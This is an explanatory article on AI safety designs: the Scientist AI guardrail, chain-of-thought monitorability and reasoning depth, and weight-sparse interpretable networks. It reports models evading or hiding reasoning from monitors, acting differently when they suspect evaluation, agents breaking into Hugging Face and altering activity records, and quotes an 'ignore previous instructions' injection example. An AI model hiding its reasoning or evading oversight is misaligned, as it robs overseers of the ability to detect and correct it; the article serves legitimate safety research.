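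The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the user could easily find the answer elsewhere, the risk without a release might be 25%. The excess would then be only 0.25, and the scaffold would release the answer despite a 30% chance of harm. This makes sense if the aim is to measure the risk the answer adds, but designers who want to refuse all help with toxins would need another rule. The comparison also assumes that silence is safe, which it may not be when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact.

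The same check could supervise other AI systems. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Explicit rules then determine whether the agent can go ahead or needs human approval.

The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it supervises, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that a weaker filter cannot reliably screen a stronger model. Supervising an agent could therefore take about as much computing power as running it.

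### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training will stop before it reaches the exact posterior, and the resulting predictor could by chance be dangerous. The main theorem in the formal paper limits the probability of this. Designers specify a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount over the whole period of use, compared with never answering.

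Training involves chance, beginning with the random initial weights of the network. The theorem states that:

probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms rely on grouping all possible predictors into bands of similar training loss, which measures overall disagreement with the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

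Suppose that in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. After training, at most one predictor in a million in each band is dangerous. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it is also at most one in a million. The proof is essentially this argument. The table shows how the bound changes with other invented values.

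| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | Informative |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 10% | Weak |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 100% | Empty |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000% | Empty |

The last two rows give no information because no probability can exceed 100%. The bound has the same form as the quantilizer's, but a quantilizer enforces its limit by how it selects actions, whereas the limit on C_bad is an assumption about training.

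Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated mistakes or very large mistakes. In one example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 divided by a 1 followed by 20,000 zeros. They give this figure only to show the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

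The mistakes could easily share a cause, though. If a predictor wrongly treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, that one error might lead it to approve all 10,000 replies. The dangerous share could then be as high as one in 100. The formal paper's appendix describes a related problem: the rarity can disappear if harmful errors fall where predictors can vary widely with little change in the loss.

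The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if something that improved accuracy also made a predictor dangerous. To check for this, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar losses and testing whether the quantities that guide training also predict dangerous behaviour.

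Experiments that found many dangerous predictors in one band could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low, but it would be hard to show that a value is right. Networks with random weights almost never predict as well as trained ones, so sampling them reveals little about the bands that matter most.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The formal paper separates its theorems from its informal arguments. Its main claims have the following status:

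| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given the limit on what training can do within a band |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people submit |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on those questions | Assumed |
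| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |
| The Predictor interprets factual statements as people intend | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Nobody has designed the prior or the data to cause harm | Assumed |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The last assumption may be difficult to satisfy because small risks can accumulate. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, and the increases add up. Each increase is far below a threshold of 0.7, but the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would then become about 2%. The paper suggests giving the system a total risk budget and leaves the details to later work.

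A simpler result does not assume that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system approaches the posterior's level of safety. This result requires no claim about dangerous predictors before that point, but it still relies on the last assumption in the table and gives no guarantee for a real system that stops training early.

### Inner optimisers and unstated knowledge

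The Predictor might become accurate by developing an inner optimiser with an aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound holds whatever the source of the predictor's errors. An inner optimiser could cause the specified harm only by underestimating risks in a coordinated way, and predictors that do this should be rare in every band.

However, an inner optimiser is a shared cause that could coordinate thousands of errors and limit them to unusual situations. The paper requires questions about safety to have a minimum weight in training. But if that weight is 5% and the optimiser gives false answers to one in 1,000 of those questions, the errors affect only 0.005% of the training loss's total weight. The stronger part of the reply is that training never rewards the optimiser for steering events, whereas reinforcement learning on outcomes might.

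A model's answers may also leave out information it has learned. Researchers call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". In Scientist AI, people can submit a statement in factual form to get the probability that it is true, instead of what a person would say about it. The Explainer must also express its reasoning as statements, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. For instance, if the Predictor gives a 90% chance that a substance is toxic and a 95% chance of harm if it is, the overall chance of harm must be at least 85.5%, so an answer of 5% would be inconsistent.

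This covers only knowledge that the system can express in words, and Bengio and colleagues say that the problem is only partly solved. For other knowledge, they rely on the bound. A reader in the forum discussion suggested that several models of the world could fit the data and each answer every question consistently. A very capable system might choose among them without anyone noticing. Averaging over all plausible theories removes this choice in principle, but an approximate average could leave some of it.

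### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a bank's customers act on the system's forecasts. If it forecasts a 5% chance that the bank will collapse, they leave their money there and the forecast is accurate. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and that forecast is accurate too. A predictor rewarded for how well its forecasts matched what happened could choose either figure, and a hidden preference could decide which.

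To avoid this, Scientist AI treats the release of a forecast as an outside intervention. The scaffold submits the question "What would the chance of a collapse be if the system announced 5%?" and repeats it with other figures. Fornasiere and colleagues took this idea from earlier work on oracles. The Predictor answers each question without choosing which forecast to release. The scaffold then picks a figure that would remain accurate once announced, using a written rule, such as preferring the least harmful, to choose if there are several. In this case it would announce 5%. If no figure would remain accurate, it can pick the one that comes closest.

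People can now inspect the code that makes the choice, but the choice relies on good answers to hypothetical questions. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem. The formal paper suggests staging small cases in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data.

### When exact inference is impossible

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior, because that would require weighing every possible theory. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can allow for approximation errors by leaving a margin. If the Predictor's estimates are within two percentage points of the posterior and the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the scaffold should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 3%. When the uncertainty is large, it should withhold the answer. They add that a shortage of computing power does not by itself create an incentive to steer events.

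Knowing how wide to make the margin is difficult. The formal paper leaves measuring this error to future work. The 2025 proposal points to existing methods that train networks to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Researchers had tried these methods only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to generate.

### Whether a non-agentic system can compete

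Drexler's critics argued that agents would outperform tools because agents can act and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases, run programs and arrange experiments while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. The Predictor then receives the results as evidence, after any new documents have been contextualised. Any trained component that selects tools must be optimised for more accurate predictions, not for effects in the world.

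The formal paper also argues that contextualisation adds information to the data without removing any. A good Predictor could therefore, in principle, predict the next word of a text as well as a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power. The 2025 proposal adds that explicit theories should reduce the amount of data needed. It acknowledges that such methods have generally been less successful when a system has to learn how the world works than when it is given the rules of a game.

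The constraints also exclude much of what makes current models capable. Developers could not use reinforcement learning on completed tasks, and the formal paper says they should not start from an existing language model, so they would have to train the Predictor from scratch. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that if a less agentic method needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the additional training might bring back some of the agency, which could reduce the safety benefit. No published experiment measures how much capability the full design would lose.

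### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers harm that arises from a single Predictor's coordinated departures from the posterior. It leaves out several other ways in which the system could cause harm:

- Misuse. A person can use an honest answer to make a weapon. The guardrail may prevent this in some cases, but the theorem does not cover it.
- Honest error. The Predictor may miss a danger because it had too little data or computing power.
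- A bad definition of harm. Designers have to specify the harmful event, and the guardrail does not check for harms outside their description.
- Manipulated inputs. Somebody could plant false measurements in the data or write questions that exploit the Predictor's weaknesses. Contextualisation may help, because it records the command "ignore previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote.
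- Agentic scaffolds. A program can repeatedly request what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer and report the result. The 2025 proposal warns that this could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even if nobody intends it.
- Several interacting predictors. The guarantee applies to one at a time, and safe components do not always form a safe system.

In the forum discussion of the risk from scaffolds, one participant argued that an oracle combined with something that acts on its advice is an agent. Another replied that an agent achieves its goal by adapting its outputs to how people respond, whereas an oracle gives the same answer however people intend to use it. This difference is real if the oracle works as intended, but it provides little protection when a scaffold searches thousands of plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted chance of success. The scaffold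 is then the optimiser, and its goal needs as much care as any other agent's.

### Progress by late 2026

According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail that blocks actions by other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, when the estimated risk is too high.

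No experimental results from a trained Scientist AI seem to have appeared by December 2026. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work is under way and that the team is evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper, which tests existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during a particular sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence perfectly. This finding is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI design.

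The formal paper suggests a cheaper experiment than building the whole system. Developers could continue training an existing language model on contextualised data with LawZero's objective, then compare its safety and accuracy with the original's. This model would not meet the paper's requirements, because it would already have learned to imitate human text. The experiment could still show whether a network learns to separate what is true from what people say, an ability that most of the later steps depend on.

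## Reasoning in readable text: limits on hidden computation

Scientist AI would require developers to train a new kind of model from scratch. The language models that companies already sell cannot carry out a very long chain of reasoning without writing part of it down. This structural limit helps with oversight, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can complete without writing any down, some of the plan has to appear in the text. This limit on hidden computation only prevents the model from keeping a long plan completely hidden. A person or another model still has to read the text and recognise what it means, so this constraint relies more on detection than a quantilizer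 or MONA does.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the previous layer's results, including those for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model picks one new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

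Inside the network, information can move up to a higher layer and across to a later token, but not back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a written token. Every hidden step moves up a layer, so a hidden chain of computation cannot have more steps than the network has layers, however long the text is.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. The model can do about 100 steps in a row between written tokens. If a calculation has 100,000 steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the model has to pass intermediate results through text about 1,000 times. If engineers change the model to run through its layers 1,000 times before it writes anything, it can do 100,000 hidden steps, enough to finish the same calculation and write only the answer.

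The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another. A layer can do an enormous number of operations at once, which shortens some long jobs. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds instead of seven. A treasure hunt can't be shortened this way, because each clue is needed to find the next.

Planning may require many steps that each depend on the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a result in complexity theory that suggests a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning before it writes a token. The result relies on unproved conjectures that most experts believe. It also concerns the hardest cases of very large problems, so it does not show that any particular harmful plan is too long to stay hidden.

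### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough measure because engineers can disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step. They break the network into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path from one interpretable step to the next.

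Their simplest example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output.

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result. This takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

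The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because there might be a shorter way to arrange the same calculation. The definition also limits the size of the arrangement, because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input could make a deep model count as shallow.

For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the bound ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 8 steps in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. The researchers' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses about as many weights per token. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so this is modest evidence about such designs in general.

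Changing the architecture has a much larger effect. The results in the table come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, except the one for looped transformers, which comes from *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | Route that hidden computation can take | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Once through the layers | Depth of one pass |
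| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along from token to token | Grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Looped transformer | Repeatedly through the same layers | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
| Continuous thought | Through the whole network for each unwritten thought | Depth of one pass × number of thoughts |
| Permanent memory that people cannot read | Through every earlier use of the memory | No fixed limit |

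All these figures depend on which steps people count as readable. A text diffusion model, for instance, drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of one such model at 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model if the intermediate drafts are readable. If they are not, the depth is roughly multiplied by the number of revisions, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

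Sheffield and colleagues, at the non-profit Redwood Research, propose a rule for deciding this. Written steps count as readable if the model first learned to produce them from material that people understand, if developers have not added outputs without a human meaning, and if they have not trained the model to use the text as a code for some other kind of data. Reinforcement learning does not break the rule, even when it makes the text hard to follow. This is a deliberate weakness, because it lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts. For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

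depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms round up to whole numbers. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example has *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072, its depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Looping it 1,000 times would raise the depth to about 8.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and the figure had grown slowly over recent years.

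### Models that reason without words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. It feeds a model's final internal state back in as the next input, instead of first reducing it to a single token as an ordinary model does. The researchers call this state a continuous thought.

This lets the model pass much more information from one step to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas an internal state of 2,048 numbers can hold thousands. A continuous thought can therefore represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut outperformed written reasoning on certain logic tasks that require a lot of search, and offered a better trade-off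 between accuracy and efficiency.

CODI, a 2025 successor to Coconut, trains a model to match the internal states of another model that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied both methods in models with up to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Recurrent-depth models, or looped transformers, became prominent in 2025. They send each token through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, which lets a smaller model do more work. In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) reports that looped models have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. On those figures, a developer who refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

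That overstates the loss from the limit itself, because looping does not have to increase the hidden depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. A developer could keep part of the saving by using a smaller block and capping the number of loops. No published comparison seems to show how much of the 50% to 90% would remain under such a cap.

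Sheffield and colleagues worry more about the newer design in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026). It writes tokens as usual but also carries internal state along a second path that can run through the whole text. People would still see a chain of thought, but the model would no longer need it for long reasoning.

### The case for keeping the limit

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which argued for protecting readable reasoning. They argued that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks, which gives overseers an unusual opportunity to notice bad intentions before a model acts. They called this opportunity fragile because developers could lose it by changing how they build or train models.

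The layer limit forces long reasoning into text, but it does not ensure that the text means what it appears to mean. The argument relies on training for that. Models learn language by imitating human writing, so the words in a chain of thought should start out with their usual meanings.

Developers can avoid giving a model a reason to disguise its reasoning. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes a rule of rewarding the results of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. A model trained this way has no direct incentive to disguise a bad idea in its chain of thought. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly because text that customers read would come under pressure to look good.

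After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn.

TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and methods, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding what to train or release. They did not ask for a ban on other architectures. Monitorability is the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing from its outputs, actions and other evidence.

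### Astra and the developers' commitments

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested developers' commitment to this position. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, and several colleagues objected that the report was causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible.

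Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues accept the figure but note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, an increase that would take years of ordinary scaling.

Several experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Competition makes this a serious concern, because a company that keeps its models shallow forgoes savings in computing power that a rival can gain by adding one loop at a time.

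So far, developers have mostly committed to measuring and reporting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" and reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools. Google DeepMind has open-sourced its depth calculator. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards, with sample inputs and outputs.

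None of these commitments sets a maximum depth. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track and publish the depth of their models, preferably as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design. A company could publish that multiple without revealing its own architecture.

### More thinking under the same limit

A limit on serial steps is less useful if a model can do more with each step, and there is strong evidence that this has happened. In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study of the models it had tested before release. The study found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

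One test measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working. AISI expressed their difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It defines the time horizon as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and estimates Astra's at between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers behind the task set had predicted that models' time horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

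Astra's depth is less than twice GPT-4's, so extra layers or loops cannot fully explain a rise of this size unless small increases in depth have very large effects. The time a human takes on a problem is also a poor guide to the number of serial steps it requires. A student may spend 40 minutes trying ideas one at a time, while a model may test many of them at once or recognise the right one immediately. The argument from depth still holds for these models, but it rules out less than it would for a weaker model with the same number of layers.

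OpenAI and its critics disagree about the cause. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI is confident its architectural changes did not reduce Astra's monitorability. Pachocki attributes part of the general decline to better pretraining, the initial stage in which models learn from text, because it makes models more capable even without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed significantly. If OpenAI is right, holding depth constant will not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. If greater depth did contribute, even a small increase can substantially reduce monitorability, which strengthens the case for a firm limit on depth.

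### What models leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers create situations in which they know something about it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt in some runs and not in others. A monitor then has to tell from the chain of thought whether the change was there. For example, they might add a suggested answer to half the questions. If the suggestion changes the model's answers but leaves no sign in the chain of thought, the stated reasoning is missing a real cause.
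- In a process test, the monitor has to identify which steps led the model to a correct answer.
- In an outcome-property test, it has to predict something about the final response, such as whether the response contains a particular fault.

In March 2026, OpenAI still found the reasoning of its models generally easy to monitor. By September, this had changed. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. According to The Stack, Astra also more often produced an empty or nearly empty chain of thought. An empty chain of thought gives a monitor nothing to read, even though it doesn't state a false reason.

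AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out without being told to.

Models can also write differently depending on who they think is reading. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. These results make a harmless-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of good intentions, though they do not show that the models were hiding harmful plans.

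Other findings are more favourable to monitoring. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and in OpenAI's alignment tests Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their activity records, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. The depth limit covers misbehaviour of the second kind.

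### Training models to reason openly

Developers might be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that rewards reasoning a monitor can use. Training on this objective improved monitorability in models where it had declined and in models where it had not, and the gains coincided with more faithful reasoning. The researchers do not yet know whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to avoid monitoring.

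This approach conflicts with OpenAI's rule against supervising the chain of thought. It also carries the usual risk of training against a monitor, that the model will learn to satisfy the monitor with incomplete explanations. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies to be cautious about any training on the chain of thought, and to consider avoiding it, even though it leaves the depth limit intact.

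Pachocki also hopes to train monitors that examine a network's internal activity as well as its text. This could help detect reasoning that the model never writes down, although a trained monitor may be hard to check if people cannot understand the internal activity.

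## Weight-sparse transformers: networks built to be readable

A monitor that reads a chain of thought can check only what the model writes down. Checking the rest requires understanding the network's internal activity, which people mostly can't do in ordinary networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks readable by removing most of their connections. They trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero, and some of the models' computations were simple enough to show in full in one diagram.

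### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Two neurons are connected if the weight between them is not zero. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), most neurons also seem to perform many distinct functions.

One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. The first neuron is active for quotation marks, the second for French, and both together for dates. A quotation mark in a French text would activate both neurons and be confused with a date, but if this happens rarely, the network loses little and gains a third concept. A person who examines only the first neuron can't tell whether its activity indicates a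 quotation mark or a date.

A connection's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. A 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online interpretability papers, reports that helpful and harmful connections in a trained transformer occur at every strength. Removing the least effective 70% of connections barely worsened the model's predictions.

Researchers often train a second model to translate a network's activity into concepts and trace the links between those concepts. Gao and colleagues object that the results may partly reflect the translation rather than the network. They also mention one such method that needed thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

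### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

Weight sparsity makes connections scarce. A model that spreads one concept over ten neurons needs connections for all ten, so training favours fewer neurons per concept. The researchers could also add neurons without adding nonzero weights, which gave the model more room for separate concepts.

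They then looked for circuits, the parts of the network that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it. The required performance was usually equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The algorithm froze every other unit at its average activity, so those units could not carry information about the input.

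### Closing a quotation

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same is true of single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. It works in four steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to opening quotation marks. One is positive for either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
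2. When the string is about to end, an attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a score. The score depends on the first neuron, so the opening mark gets a high one.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output from the earlier tokens, mostly from those with high scores.
4. A positive result makes the model write a double mark, and a negative result makes it write a single one.

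Suppose the opening mark has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. Attention is proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the opening mark receives:

*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 10) ≈ 148.4 / 158.4 ≈ 0.94

If the second neuron outputs +1 for a double mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head copies +0.94. For a single mark, it copies −0.94. The words inside the string have almost no effect.

The circuit did the task almost perfectly with the rest of the network frozen. When the researchers disabled the circuits and left everything else working, performance on the tasks fell sharply. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Some, but not all, of its units had the same meaning throughout the training data.

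### A mistake predicted from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold.

This example uses an invented threshold of 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket. A list inside another list, with two opening brackets in ten tokens, has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. But if a longer inner list brings the total to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also raise the average for a simple list enough that the model wrongly writes two.

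Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The confirmed predictions are the paper's best evidence that reading a circuit can reveal a failure before anyone observes it. These failures were easy to confirm, though, because checking the model's answer only requires counting brackets.

The bracket circuit is also much less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits parts with another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They chose all three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

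### The price of readability

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Setting more weights to zero in a network of a given size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

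Part of the reason is hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights do not form. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks and 60 trillion on everything else, a 16-fold difference. They think better software and training methods could reduce the inefficiency, but they do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or to reach frontier capabilities.

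They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit and the high training cost as unsolved.

Deleting weights from a dense network after training does not seem to have the same effect as training a sparse one, though it would take less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on a transformer that classifies images. In one comparison, circuits in the original network contained 19.8% of its units, and deleting 70% of the weights increased this share by about one percentage point. The experiment used a different kind of task and far fewer zero weights than OpenAI's sparsest models, but it suggests that a network has to be trained under the constraint to benefit from it.

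### Bridges to existing models

Because developers are unlikely to replace their dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activity in each layer of one model into activity in the other. Training rewarded accurate translation and required the output to stay the same when a computation began in one model and finished in the other.

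The researchers tested this with the quotation task, giving the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the unit that encodes the type of mark to indicate a single mark, then sent that change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

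These results suggest that the two models represent some concepts in related ways. They do not show that the dense model uses the same circuit, and a sparse model that reproduces most of a dense model's behaviour could still miss the part that matters for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training bridged models only on important situations, such as those involving deception. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead extracts circuits from dense models by splitting their weights into sparse parts.

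### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful for oversight only if the full model computes its answers the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated OpenAI's main results on simple English tasks, including one in which the model had to match a pronoun to one of ten common first names. Drori then presented four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces unfaithful circuits.

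Suppose, for example, that the full model recognises all ten names individually, but five of them also weakly activate a unit for some unrelated topic. Pruning favours small circuits, so it might keep that one unit and discard the rest. The resulting circuit would do the task and be easy to understand, but it would misrepresent how the model normally does it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average activity is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant unit's activity with values it has on other text, and would also swap values that supposedly mean the same thing. Their circuits do not fully pass this stricter test. The correct predictions about brackets are stronger evidence because the researchers checked them on the complete model, but they support only the bracket circuit.

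### Larger models and smaller explanations

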